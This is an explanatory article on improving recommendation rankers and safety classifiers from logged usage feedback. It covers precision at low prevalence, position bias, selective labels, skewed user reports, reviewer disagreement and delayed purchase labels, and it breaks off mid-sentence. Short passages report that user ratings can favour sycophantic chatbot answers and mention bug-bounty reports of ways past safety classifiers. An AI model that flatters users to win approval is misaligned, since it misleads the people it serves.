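# How recommendation and safety models are improved from real-world usage feedback

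## What rankers and safety classifiers do, and how they are revised

Online platforms and AI companies use two kinds of machine-learning model to control what reaches their users. A ranker scores items such as posts, films or songs for a particular person, and the scores determine which items appear and in what order. A safety classifier scores content or conversations for harm, and a high score triggers a block, a human review or a switch to another model. Companies keep revising both because catalogues, users and forms of abuse keep changing. They base each revision on logged data, which records what the running model showed or flagged and what people did next. This usage feedback includes clicks, viewing time, skips, complaints, appeals and reviewers' decisions.

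### Rankers

A ranker collects candidates, scores them, puts them in order and shows the top of the list. Instagram's feed works this way, according to Meta's public description, *Instagram Feed AI system* (updated June 2026). The system gathers posts from the accounts a user follows and removes those that break the platform's rules. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 700 posts. Other models estimate, among other things, how long the user will spend on each post and how likely the user is to skip it, send it to a friend or visit the author's profile. Finally, the system computes a relevance score for about 500 posts and sorts them by it, with some adjustment to keep a mix of content types.

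Running the best available model on every candidate would be too slow, so many large rankers narrow the candidates in stages. *UniRec* (2026) uses test data from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, whose logs show six stages with 8,000, 3,000, 500, 100, 10 and 6 candidates. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a process with fewer stages behind the homepage of the streaming service Disney+. Retrieval systems propose titles, and one ranker scores thousands of them per request, with a median delay of at most 50 milliseconds. The ranker's main output is good only for sorting titles. It looks like the probability that the user will watch a title, but a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such users would watch it.

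### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier also produces a score, and the system acts when the score exceeds a threshold. In Meta's moderation of Facebook and Instagram, one model estimates whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and separate enforcement software determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer (Meta, 2022).

Safety classifiers check every request to Claude Fable, a family of highly capable chat models from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists what the classifiers look for, including offensive hacking techniques and much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. They check everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger them as well as the user's own words. When they flag a request, a less capable model usually answers as a fallback, and the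 user sees a notice. The classifiers block attempts to extract the model's reasoning without a fallback. Anthropic made the checks broad on purpose, and it advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable for now.

Safety classifiers can also be arranged as a funnel. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a detector that needs very little computation screens all traffic using the chat model's internal activity, then passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for its earlier design, which had no such first screen.

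### Precision, recall and the effect of rarity

A classifier's decision can turn out in four ways. It can flag harmful content (a true positive, TP), flag harmless content (a false positive, FP), let harmful content through (a false negative, FN) or let harmless content through (a true negative, TN). Three standard measures follow from these counts, as Google defines them in its machine-learning course:

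- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly harmful cases that the classifier flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful. It is a property of the traffic rather than the classifier, but it has a large effect on the classifier's precision.

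If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, the prevalence is 0.01%. A classifier with 95% recall and a 0.05% false positive rate would catch 95 of the harmful conversations, but it would also flag about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 500 | 595 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 999,400 | 999,405 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

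Precision is 95 / 595, or about 16%. About five of every six flags are wrong, although the classifier flags only one in 2,000 harmless conversations.

These inputs are realistic, though they come from different systems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The false positive rate matches the 0.05% of harmless queries that Anthropic's two-stage system refused during a month of live traffic. The 95% recall is an assumption and, in practice, the hardest of the three numbers to check.

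Writing p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the general relation is:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

If p increases to 1% and nothing else changes, precision rises from 16% to 95%. So a team that tests its classifier on data where one conversation in a hundred is harmful will see high precision, then find that most flags are wrong in live use. This is a simple case of distribution shift, a difference between test data and live data. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

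Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is not a useful measure here. The classifier in the example makes 505 mistakes in a million decisions, for an accuracy of 99.95%. A program that never flagged anything would make 100 mistakes, for an accuracy of 99.99%.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.005% but lowers recall to 70%. The classifier now produces 70 correct flags and about 50 false ones, so precision rises to 58%, but it misses 30 harmful conversations instead of 5. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens after a flag. Reviewers can read 500 false flags at some expense. Banning 500 innocent users would be far more serious, and a fallback is somewhere in between, since the user still gets an answer.

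### The revision cycle

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who run machine-learning models in live products, from chatbots to self-driving cars. The engineers worked in a loop of preparing data, experimenting, evaluating while releasing in stages, and monitoring. In more detail, the loop for a ranker or a safety classifier has seven steps: log, label, retrain or change the threshold, test offline, test live, release, and monitor.

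Logging and labelling are nearly a single step for a ranker, because users' behaviour supplies the labels. At Disney+, a daily job collects the titles people chose to watch, treating each first viewing as a positive example and random titles from the catalogue as negative ones. This produces hundreds of millions of training examples. Safety labels usually have to come from a person. Meta sends posts that its models are unsure about to review teams, whose decisions become training data. Such labels can be slow to arrive. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that feedback always came at least two weeks late, and another engineer's company hired freelancers to label about 20 cases a day by hand.

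With fresh labels, a team can either retrain the model or just move the threshold. Moving the threshold is faster, which matters where policy changes often. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that looks for risky accounts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, where operators need to adjust the threshold without waiting for a new model. For this, the scores only have to put accounts in the right order, much like a ranker's scores.

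A new threshold does not change that order, however, so it cannot reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas retraining can. Wu and colleagues compared their model with and without extra training on text about the platform's policies. With thresholds set for 95% precision, the extra training raised recall on risky accounts from 56.2% to 71.3%. Overall accuracy barely changed (84.0% before, 83.5% after), so a team watching only accuracy would have missed the gain. The exact size of the gain is less certain because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same 1,000 accounts they used to measure recall, and a few borderline accounts can shift the figure.

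Developers then test the new model offline, on stored data, without affecting users. Disney+ also checks each ranker with invented viewer profiles and blocks any that fail. For content moderation, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes comparing new systems with the company's most experienced reviewers and requiring a new system to consistently beat the existing one before replacing it. A live test then exposes some users to the change, typically through an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to the old or the new version. Offline and live results can differ. The ranker that Disney+ released had scored lower offline than a simpler variant, but it produced the largest rise in engagement in the live test, though only by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

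Teams often release changes gradually. The engineers in the interviews sent changes to growing fractions of users and checked the results at each stage. Anthropic updated its biology classifier in its own apps and developer platform on August 6, 2026, and planned to update it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later. After release, teams watch for complaints and sudden changes in the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers.

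Engineers told Shankar and colleagues of retraining schedules ranging from hourly to every few months, and none reported a scientific method for choosing one. Most deployed models change only when developers release a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual pattern for large language models: developers train the model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, and it does not learn from its conversations until they build the next version. The video ranker in *TubiFM* (2026) gets a new version every day.

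A few rankers learn almost continuously. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender for the streaming service Yandex Music that receives new weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, every 10 minutes. Half the time, the live model has learned from a listener's action within 45 minutes. Some parts stay fixed, including the codes that represent each track. Fast updating keeps a ranker current, but it weakens the guarantee that a test provides, because the result describes only the exact model tested and Yandex Music is running a different one 10 minutes later.

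### Plentiful signals and rare events

Yandex Music can update so quickly because every play or skip provides some evidence of how good the last recommendation was. Each signal is weak. Music on a smart speaker, for example, often plays while the listener is doing something else, so a song that runs to the end may have pleased the listener or gone unnoticed. Random noise tends to average out over millions of plays, but a bias that affects all the plays in the same direction does not.

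Safety classifiers have the opposite problem, because harmful cases are rare. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a reviewer reading conversations at random would find about one harmful case in 10,000. Expert reviewers are expensive and do not always agree. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate its model's replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

Wrongly blocked requests are also easier to notice than missed harm. People whose harmless requests are blocked have a reason to complain, but people who obtain something harmful usually don't, and their conversations look like harmless ones in the log. The flags alone therefore can't be used to measure how much harm gets past the classifier. For this reason, YouTube samples all views on the site, has reviewers judge the videos, and uses their decisions to estimate what share of views went to videos that break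 the rules, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Counting views gives more weight to a video that thousands of people saw within hours than to one that stayed up for a day and reached a hundred. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* uses this comparison to justify the measure.

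## What usage feedback records and what it leaves out

YouTube's random sample of views provides information that ordinary usage data lack. Usage data are plentiful and easy to collect, but each signal records only some people's reactions to some of the content, and the missing reactions usually differ from the recorded ones. A team that knows what is missing can sometimes correct for it.

### Signals about what people like

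*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) divides signals into explicit and implicit. People give explicit signals when they express an opinion, for example with a rating or a like. Implicit signals are actions such as clicks, views and purchases, from which a developer has to infer an opinion.

A click shows that something about an item, often just its title or picture, made a person want to open it, but not whether the person was glad afterwards. Watch time is a better measure of satisfaction, since people tend to abandon what bores them, but it also counts time when nobody is paying attention, and a long video can collect more minutes than a short one that the viewer liked better. A developer can learn very little from the absence of a click, which, as Mancino and colleagues point out, need not mean dislike.

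A skip is more informative because the person has seen the item, but it doesn't record why they skipped it. In a survey of teenagers reported in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), over 70% said they swipe past harmful videos on the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai. The log records a swipe past a dangerous stunt the same way as a swipe past a dull one, so a ranker may learn to show that viewer fewer such videos while the safety classifier learns nothing from the swipe.

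Hiding a post is deliberate, so it is a clearer signal, but few people use such controls. When the neighbourhood network Nextdoor filtered offensive comments by default, members used the switch to restore them in under 1% of the instances where it appeared, according to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026).

A rating is an imperfect record of how much a person liked something. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews research that found that people rate the same item differently on different occasions, and that showing them a predicted rating shifts their own rating towards it. People also choose to watch films they expect to like, so a film's average rating may overstate how much a random viewer would enjoy it.

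For chatbots, the usual explicit signal is a thumbs up or down. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes this feedback as sparse, noisy and mostly limited to accepting or rejecting an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favour answers that agree with the user. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. These ratings reflect how users felt about an answer at the time, before they had a chance to act on it and regret it.

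Users' follow-up messages are also feedback. In the chat logs that *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines, these messages often contain complaints or corrections but rarely praise. Satisfied users mostly move on without comment, and so do some who have given up. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models that used such corrections resolved 9% to 32% more cases than models that didn't. But AI judges often preferred the answers written without the feedback, so a team that relies on such a judge could discard a real improvement.

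### Signals about harm

A user report shows that one person objected to an item. It is evidence of a possible false negative, but the item may not break any rule.

Appeals reveal false positives. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that on the social network Bluesky, one label for sexual content in figurative form took far longer to appear than automated labels do. According to Bluesky's own moderation report, which the paper cites, moderators mostly applied the label after users had appealed against automated misclassifications of figurative art. A team can use a group of appeals like this to find a type of content that its classifier misclassifies. But people can appeal only against decisions they know about, and they may never learn that a platform has quietly demoted their post.

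Bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders to find ways past a safety classifier. A good bounty report describes a false negative that the team can reproduce, which makes it some of the clearest evidence available. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how often ordinary users obtain harmful content, because it depends on the reward and how many people are looking.

Reviewers' labels come closest to a direct measurement of harm, and most training and testing of safety classifiers depends on them. The labels cover only what someone sends for review, and reviewers can disagree.

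### Position bias

People are more likely to notice the items at the top of a list, so those items collect more clicks whatever their quality. A standard way to separate the two effects is the examination model, which treats a click as the product of two probabilities:

P(click) = P(seen at that position) × P(relevant)

An item is "relevant" here if the user would click it on seeing it. Suppose item A is in slot 1, which users look at 80% of the time, and item B is in slot 4, which they look at 20% of the time.

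| | Slot | Clicks per showing | Slot looked at | Estimated relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | 8% | 80% | 8 / 80 = 10% |
| Item B | 4 | 3% | 20% | 3 / 20 = 15% |

Item A gets more than twice as many clicks as item B, but B is better. A ranker trained on raw clicks would keep A on top.

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) builds this correction into the training of a ranker. The method divides each click by the probability that the user looked at the slot, so a click on A counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 clicks and a click on B as 1 / 0.2 = 5. Over 1,000 showings of each, A's 80 clicks become 100 and B's 30 become 150, the numbers expected if everyone had looked at both. Because only clicks enter the sum, the method doesn't require guessing why people ignored the other items.

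Joachims and colleagues estimated the looking probabilities in a small experiment. For seven days, they had a live search engine for scientific articles swap the top result with the one in a randomly chosen slot among the first 21. The same article then appeared sometimes at the top and sometimes lower down, so any difference in its click rate had to come from its position. If users click an article 8% of the time in slot 1 and 2% of the time in slot 4, they look at slot 4 a quarter as often as slot 1. The experiment gives only these ratios, but they are enough to rank items. The lowest ratio, relative to the top slot, was about 0.12.

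The researchers then trained two rankers on 21 days of clicks, one with the correction and one without. For each live query, they merged the two rankers' results into a single list and recorded which ranker's results drew more clicks. The corrected ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. The sample is small, but a split this uneven would be unlikely (p = 0.006) if the two rankers were equally good. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (Aslanyan and Porwal, 2018) also found that corrected rankers beat an uncorrected one for eBay's search, but only in offline tests.

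Collecting more clicks does not remove the bias. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that an uncorrected ranker barely improved as clicks accumulated, while a corrected one approached the quality of a ranker trained on complete human ratings. With little data, the uncorrected ranker did better, because a few heavily weighted clicks can strongly affect the corrected ranker's results. Capping the weights reduces this problem but leaves some bias.

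The correction depends on good estimates of how often users look at each slot. In the example, B scores higher only if users look at slot 4 less than 30% of the time. If the team wrongly estimated 10%, B's estimated relevance would double to 30%. Joachims and colleagues found that underestimating small probabilities can do harm, while overestimating them is safer because it only leaves part of the old bias in place. If users never look at a slot, its items get no clicks, and weighting can't correct for that.

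The simple model also fails when people trust the ranking. Some click the top result because they assume the search engine put it there for a reason, so even an irrelevant item gets extra clicks in slot 1. The model has only one number per slot, so it can't separate how often people look at a slot from how much they trust it. Accidental clicks are less of a problem if they are equally common in every slot. The corrected ranker kept its lead in simulations where about 60% of all clicks went to irrelevant results.

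### Selective labels

If the ranker never shows an item, there are no clicks on it to correct. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studied this kind of gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person, so the known outcomes give little information about the people whom judges kept in jail.

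Gaps in usage feedback make some changes easier to evaluate than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a small business lender that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the lender could check the repayment record to see which decision was right. It had no repayment record for loans that the model would have approved but an officer had refused, because those loans were never made.

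When a new ranker ranks highly items that the old one left out, there is no usage feedback on how people would respond to them. If training treats those items as unwanted, the new ranker learns to repeat the old one's mistakes. Platforms can fill some of the gap by deliberately showing a few items that the ranker would have left out.

Usage feedback on safety classifiers is incomplete on both sides of the blocking threshold. Blocked content reaches no audience, so no user reactions can show that it was harmless. A reviewer can read a blocked post, but nobody can observe what a chatbot user would have done with a blocked answer. Content below the threshold reaches users, but reviewers seldom see it. A team that retrains only on reviewed flags therefore sees mostly the kinds of harm that its classifier already catches. Random audits of unflagged traffic are one way to find the harm the classifier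 misses.

We can calculate how much uncertainty the logs leave. Suppose a new version would let through 200 of the 595 conversations that the classifier flagged in the previous section's example, and nobody has reviewed those 200. From the log alone, anywhere from 0 to 200 of them could be harmful. D'Amour explains that this range widens with the share of cases that the live system refused and the new one would accept. Two live systems with different standards can narrow the range, because each supplies outcomes for some cases that the other refused.

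Lakkaraju and colleagues also used differences in how strict judges are. Their method, called contraction, starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, since those outcomes are known. The model then selects more of these defendants to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare how many of the defendants released by the model and by that judge failed to appear.

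Reweighting, which works for position bias, often fails here. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections can fail even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. A classifier with a fixed threshold is an extreme case because it blocks every item above the threshold. The chance of observing an outcome for those items is zero, as it is for items in a slot that nobody looks at.

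### Who reports and who stays silent

Users report far less harmful content than they say they see. In a February 2026 survey, 77% of adult internet users in the UK said they had encountered hateful content online in the past year, and 58% said they saw it every week, according to *Experiences of hateful content* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. In a 2023 Ofcom survey, only 20% of users had reported the last harmful item they came across.

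Children report even less. The Lisbon Council's *Children Aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content* summarises figures from Ofcom's *Children's online experiences research report* (2026). Of the children who had come across harmful content, 12% reported it, 11% used blocking, and 47% ignored it or scrolled past. These figures come from the children's own accounts, so they leave out anything the children did not recognise as harmful.

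App design may be part of the reason. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) reports that Instagram and YouTube put the report option behind a three-dot menu. Participants had trouble working out how to get to it, and one said "I can't find it" before reaching it. A platform could therefore change its number of reports by moving the button, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

Other people doubt that reporting will help. Everyone interviewed for *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) agreed that reporting abusers is important, but only a few had reported the abuse they described. Several thought that platforms receive too many reports to act on them. Ofcom's figures on children give some support to this view. After new child-safety duties took effect in the UK, the share of children's reports that led to removal fell from 41% to 27%, according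 to the Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of reporting harmful content among 11-17 year olds*. The drop could mean that platforms became less strict or that children reported more content that broke no rule.

A low reporting rate matters less for content with a large audience. If each viewer has a 2% chance of reporting a harmful post, and viewers act independently, a post with 100 viewers has an 87% chance of at least one report. With five viewers, the chance is about 10%. A private conversation with a chatbot has one viewer, who may have asked for the harmful material.

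The reports that users do file are also skewed. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025) describes five experiments, each with more than 300 Americans. Participants read invented comments below a news story, half of them abusive and half mildly critical, and flagged those they would normally report. They flagged 47% to 60% of the abuse and no more than 3.5% of the criticism, but they flagged more of the abuse aimed at their own side. This gap was widest when the abuse targeted women on either side of the abortion debate, where participants flagged 65.4% of abuse against their own side and 53.7% of abuse against the other. The gap narrowed, to 60.4% against 56.6%, when both kinds appeared in the same feed.

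Enock and colleagues summarise the bias by saying that people are 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own group, but those percentages compare odds. The widest gap in flagging rates is about 22% (65.4 / 53.7). People probably report less in daily life than in the experiments, because the researchers paid the participants and reminded them to use the flag.

A classifier trained on such flags would learn to protect whichever groups report the most. An organised group can exploit this by sending false reports about a person it wants to silence, and the number of reports then reflects the size of the group. Nextdoor's comment filter had some protection against this because it hid a comment only if at least one member had reported it and a model also predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. But abuse that nobody reported stayed up, even if the model predicted that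 moderators would remove it.

The mix of people who give feedback can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful patterns became more common in Claude feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the conversations had changed or different users had started giving feedback.

### Disagreement among reviewers

Raw agreement between reviewers is misleading when harm is rare, because two people who call almost everything harmless will agree most of the time by chance. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

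kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Raters can agree closely when the harm is visible and the question is narrow. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) reports an audit in which 50 people judged 790 short AI-generated video clips, with at least three judgments per clip. Kappa was 0.86 for whether to withhold the video and 0.79 for the type of harm. Agreement on severity, calculated with a similar measure for ordered scales, was 0.74. An automatic labeller had already marked many of the clips as harmful, so agreement on borderline cases from live traffic could well be lower.

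Comments are harder to judge, and some teams now use AI models to label them. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares labels from Anthropic's Haiku model with human labels on 1.25 million comments under news articles. Haiku flagged 65.1% of the comments that the human labels marked as toxic and 18.8% of the others. These rates imply that the two agreed on about 80% of comments. Chance alone would produce 73.5% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is only 0.25. Only 22% of the comments Haiku flagged had a toxic human label. A stricter threshold might reduce the disagreement, since Haiku flagged 22% of all comments and the human labels only about 8%.

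A moderation log typically holds one decision per comment, which hides much of the disagreement between people. *Venire* (2024) describes a system that predicts which comments moderators would disagree about, so that a panel can review them. Its developers needed extra data to check these predictions, so they collected ten labels for each test comment.

Disagreement among raters also limits what a test can show. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed on only about three-quarters of cases. A classifier that matched one clinician that often would look mediocre, even though another clinician would match no more often.

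### Behaviour or stated preference

Researchers disagree about whether developers learn more about what users want by observing their behaviour or by asking them. One argument for observing behaviour is that it provides more data. When MovieLens, a film recommendation site, asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, members left 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts unanswered. People are also poor at predicting their own enjoyment. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted their reaction to an event better from a stranger's report of it than from a description of the event.

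Stated interests can also be too coarse. In data on 698 news readers, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) finds that 77% had stated an interest in the category they clicked most. Yet their profiles gave that category an average weight of only 14% and missed much of the variety in what they read.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) found that young Americans engaged with low-quality news posts that they said they did not want. Of the 38 people who passed the study's other checks, 34 showed such a gap. The researchers then interviewed 20 of them, who built feeds for an imaginary user and considered the results better than a feed designed to maximise engagement. This is weak evidence about what people would choose for themselves, because it is easy to say that one prefers accurate news, and the participants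 did not have to use the feeds they built.

The MovieLens data allow a more direct comparison because Chen and colleagues could check predictions against later ratings. Members' own forecasts correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's recommender and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger models that the researchers trained. Adding the forecast to all the information the models used cut the squared prediction error by 26%. The advantage was smaller for ranking. When a member later rated two films differently, the member's forecasts had put them in the right order 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the trained models, a difference that could be due to chance. For old films with many ratings, the models did at least as well as the members.

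Only 551 of the 26,020 forecasts could be checked, because most members never went on to rate the film. The test also favours the members in one respect, because it measures success by ratings, which are stated opinions. A comparison based on which films people finished might have had a different result. The models also learned from ratings, so the result doesn't show that asking people works better than using their clicks or watch time.

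The dispute over whether to rely on behaviour or stated preferences depends mainly on which outcome a model should predict. Behaviour is the natural evidence for what a person will do next, while a stated preference is closer to how the person will judge it. Neither can serve as a neutral test of the other. An independent measure, such as whether people regret their choices a month later, would help settle the dispute, but logs do not contain it, so some platforms train rankers partly on survey answers.

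The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback is also becoming less clear. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes users who deliberately steer their feeds by changing what they click and watch. Someone who lingers on a cooking video to get more like it is stating a preference, but the log records only watch time.

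## Turning feedback into a new ranking model

Before a ranker can learn from a click or a purchase, a team has to match the outcome with the recommendation that led to it, and some outcomes arrive weeks late. Much of the recent evidence on retraining comes from advertising. An ad ranker estimates how likely a person is to click on an ad or buy the product afterwards. Platforms use these estimates to run ad auctions and pace advertisers' budgets, so stale or biased estimates directly cost money.

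### One retraining cycle

A typical cycle for an ad ranker has six steps:

1. Join the log of ads shown with the log of clicks and purchases. Each record should keep the information the ranker had at the time, because later information won't be available when the new model ranks ads.
2. Wait for late outcomes. Clicks come within seconds, but purchases can take weeks.
3. Build the training examples. Each one gets a label, such as "bought" or "did not buy", and the team corrects for known biases such as position.
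4. Train the model, starting either from the current weights or from scratch.
5. Test the new model on data from after the training period, checking both its ordering and its calibration.
6. Release the model if it passes, and otherwise keep the current one.

A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often the events happen. For example, if it gives each click in a group a 2% chance of leading to a purchase, about 2% of those clicks should lead to one. AUC (area under the curve), the usual measure of how well a model orders examples, doesn't measure calibration. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive example, such as a click that led to a purchase, above a random negative one. Random guessing gets an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect order gets 1.

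Doubling every estimate would leave AUC unchanged, but such errors matter in an auction. Suppose an advertiser pays $10 per purchase and 2% of clicks on its ad lead to one, so a click is worth 20 cents. If the model puts the rate at 4%, the platform values the click at 40 cents and may choose this ad over one whose clicks are worth 30 cents.

Some teams therefore make calibration a condition of release. *Trinity* (2026) describes a recommender for new users, whose behaviour is so volatile that training on the latest day's data sometimes makes the model worse. The system accepts a new version only if AUC improves and the mismatch between predicted and actual clicks does not grow beyond a small tolerance.

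### Waiting for late purchases

The video company Kuaishou trains its ad models to predict whether a click will lead to a conversion, such as a purchase or another action the advertiser wants, within 30 days. Waiting the full 30 days gives correct labels, but by then the newest example is a month old and the ad campaign may have ended. If the model is trained after an hour instead, the examples are fresh, but everyone who buys the next day is labeled as a non-buyer.

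Suppose 1,000 people click on an ad for shoes and 20 of them buy within 30 days, 12 of them in the first hour. After an hour, the data show a purchase rate of 1.2% instead of 2%. A team that knows how quickly purchases arrive can correct for this:

30-day rate = one-hour rate / share of purchases that arrive in the first hour

For the shoes, that gives a 30-day rate of 1.2% / 0.6 = 2%. But an ad for sofas might also show 1.2% after an hour when only 30% of its purchases come that early. Its 30-day rate would be 4%, twice that of the shoes, and we couldn't see the difference from the one-hour data alone.

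The delays are also hard to measure. If a campaign started yesterday, every purchase came within a day of the click because there are no older clicks. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou's system handles this. The system records how many conversions it expected from earlier clicks and uses that record to work out whether short delays are typical or just reflect a recent burst of traffic. Late conversions update only the estimate of delays, while the main model learns from fresh clicks. The hourly update takes 29 minutes.

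Li and colleagues measured how much early labels hurt performance by comparing a model that learned from one-hour labels with one that received the final labels in advance, which would be impossible in a live system. They used Kuaishou's own data and a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo.

| | Criteo (AUC) | Kuaishou (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour labels | 0.8353 | 0.9076 |
| One-hour labels with the delay correction | 0.8413 | 0.9185 |
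| Final labels, known in advance | 0.8426 | 0.9226 |

The correction recovered 82% of the loss on Criteo's data and 73% on Kuaishou's. All three models learned from fresh clicks, so the comparison shows how much wrong labels hurt performance but not how much waiting 30 days would.

In an eight-day A/B test on Kuaishou's Kwai app, the new system increased conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% compared with the previous model, which already corrected for delays in a simpler way. The ratio of predicted to actual conversions rose from 0.961 to 0.990, where 1 is ideal. Li and colleagues calculated these results only after every click in the test had passed its 30-day limit, so late outcomes slowed the evaluation as well as the training.

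Another remedy is to split the waiting period. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, give one model several outputs, each for a different time window. With three windows, these might be the first day, the rest of the first week and the rest of the month. The first-day output can learn from clicks as soon as they are a day old. Each output estimates the chance h that someone who has not yet bought will buy in that window, and the model combines them:

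P(purchase) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)

With chances of 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%, the total is about 2%. This method never has to count a possible late buyer as a refusal, but its estimates for slow buyers still depend on older data. In the researchers' tests, it was about as accurate as FSIW, an established method that reweights recent examples to correct for missing purchases. Splitting the period also lets it predict when a purchase is likely to happen.

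Most research on late outcomes covers only whether someone will buy. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) extends the problem to how much money a click will bring in.

### Full retraining, fine-tuning and streaming

Teams can rebuild a model from scratch, fine-tune the current one on recent data, or update it continuously. The table lists typical features of each approach, though real systems vary and often combine approaches.

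| | Starting point | Training data | Age of the newest data | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Scratch | Months of logs | Days or weeks | High cost, and stale weights between releases |
| Daily fine-tuning | Current weights | The last few days | One or two days | Overwriting older patterns |
| Streaming updates | Current weights | Events as they arrive | Minutes | Incomplete labels and little time for testing |

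Fine-tuning takes less computation than training from scratch because the model keeps most of what it has learned, though it can lose some of it. *WeightRec* (2026) tests small edits to a recommender's weights, chosen with the help of a language model. In two settings, recommendations were 0.50 and 0.73 percentage points more accurate when the edits were kept separate from the weights than when they were written into the weights and the model was trained further. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the further training overwrote the edits.

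ByteDance's Monolith, which the company described in 2022, is an early example of streaming at large scale. It trained on user actions as they arrived and, every few minutes, copied the changed weights to the machines serving users. Since then, model size has become a serious obstacle. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* that sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a standard data-centre link takes more than 26 minutes. At ByteDance, more than a tenth of the stored user and item data in a model changes every 10 minutes, so copying would fall behind the changes in a model of that size.

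One response is to send only the largest changes. Yu and colleagues instead train a small correction on the serving machines, using processors that are otherwise mostly idle and about 2% more memory. Errors accumulate in these corrections, so the system still copies over the full model every hour, and engineers can retrain it completely after days or weeks. In tests on stored data, the method outperformed 10-minute updates from a central model by 0.09% to 0.20% in AUC.

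### What stale weights cost

How often a team should update a model depends on how quickly it gets worse. Simply comparing an old model with a newer one can mislead, because the newer one was usually trained on more data as well as fresher data.

*X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in its test of an ad ranker for a large bidding system. The researchers froze one version of the model and tested it on days that began zero to four days after its training data ended. They kept the users' histories up to date, so only the weights aged. They compared the model with the existing production system on each day, which reduced the effect of some days being easier to predict than others.

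Their measure was normalised entropy. It starts from log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened, and divides the model's average log loss by that of a model that always predicts the average click rate p:

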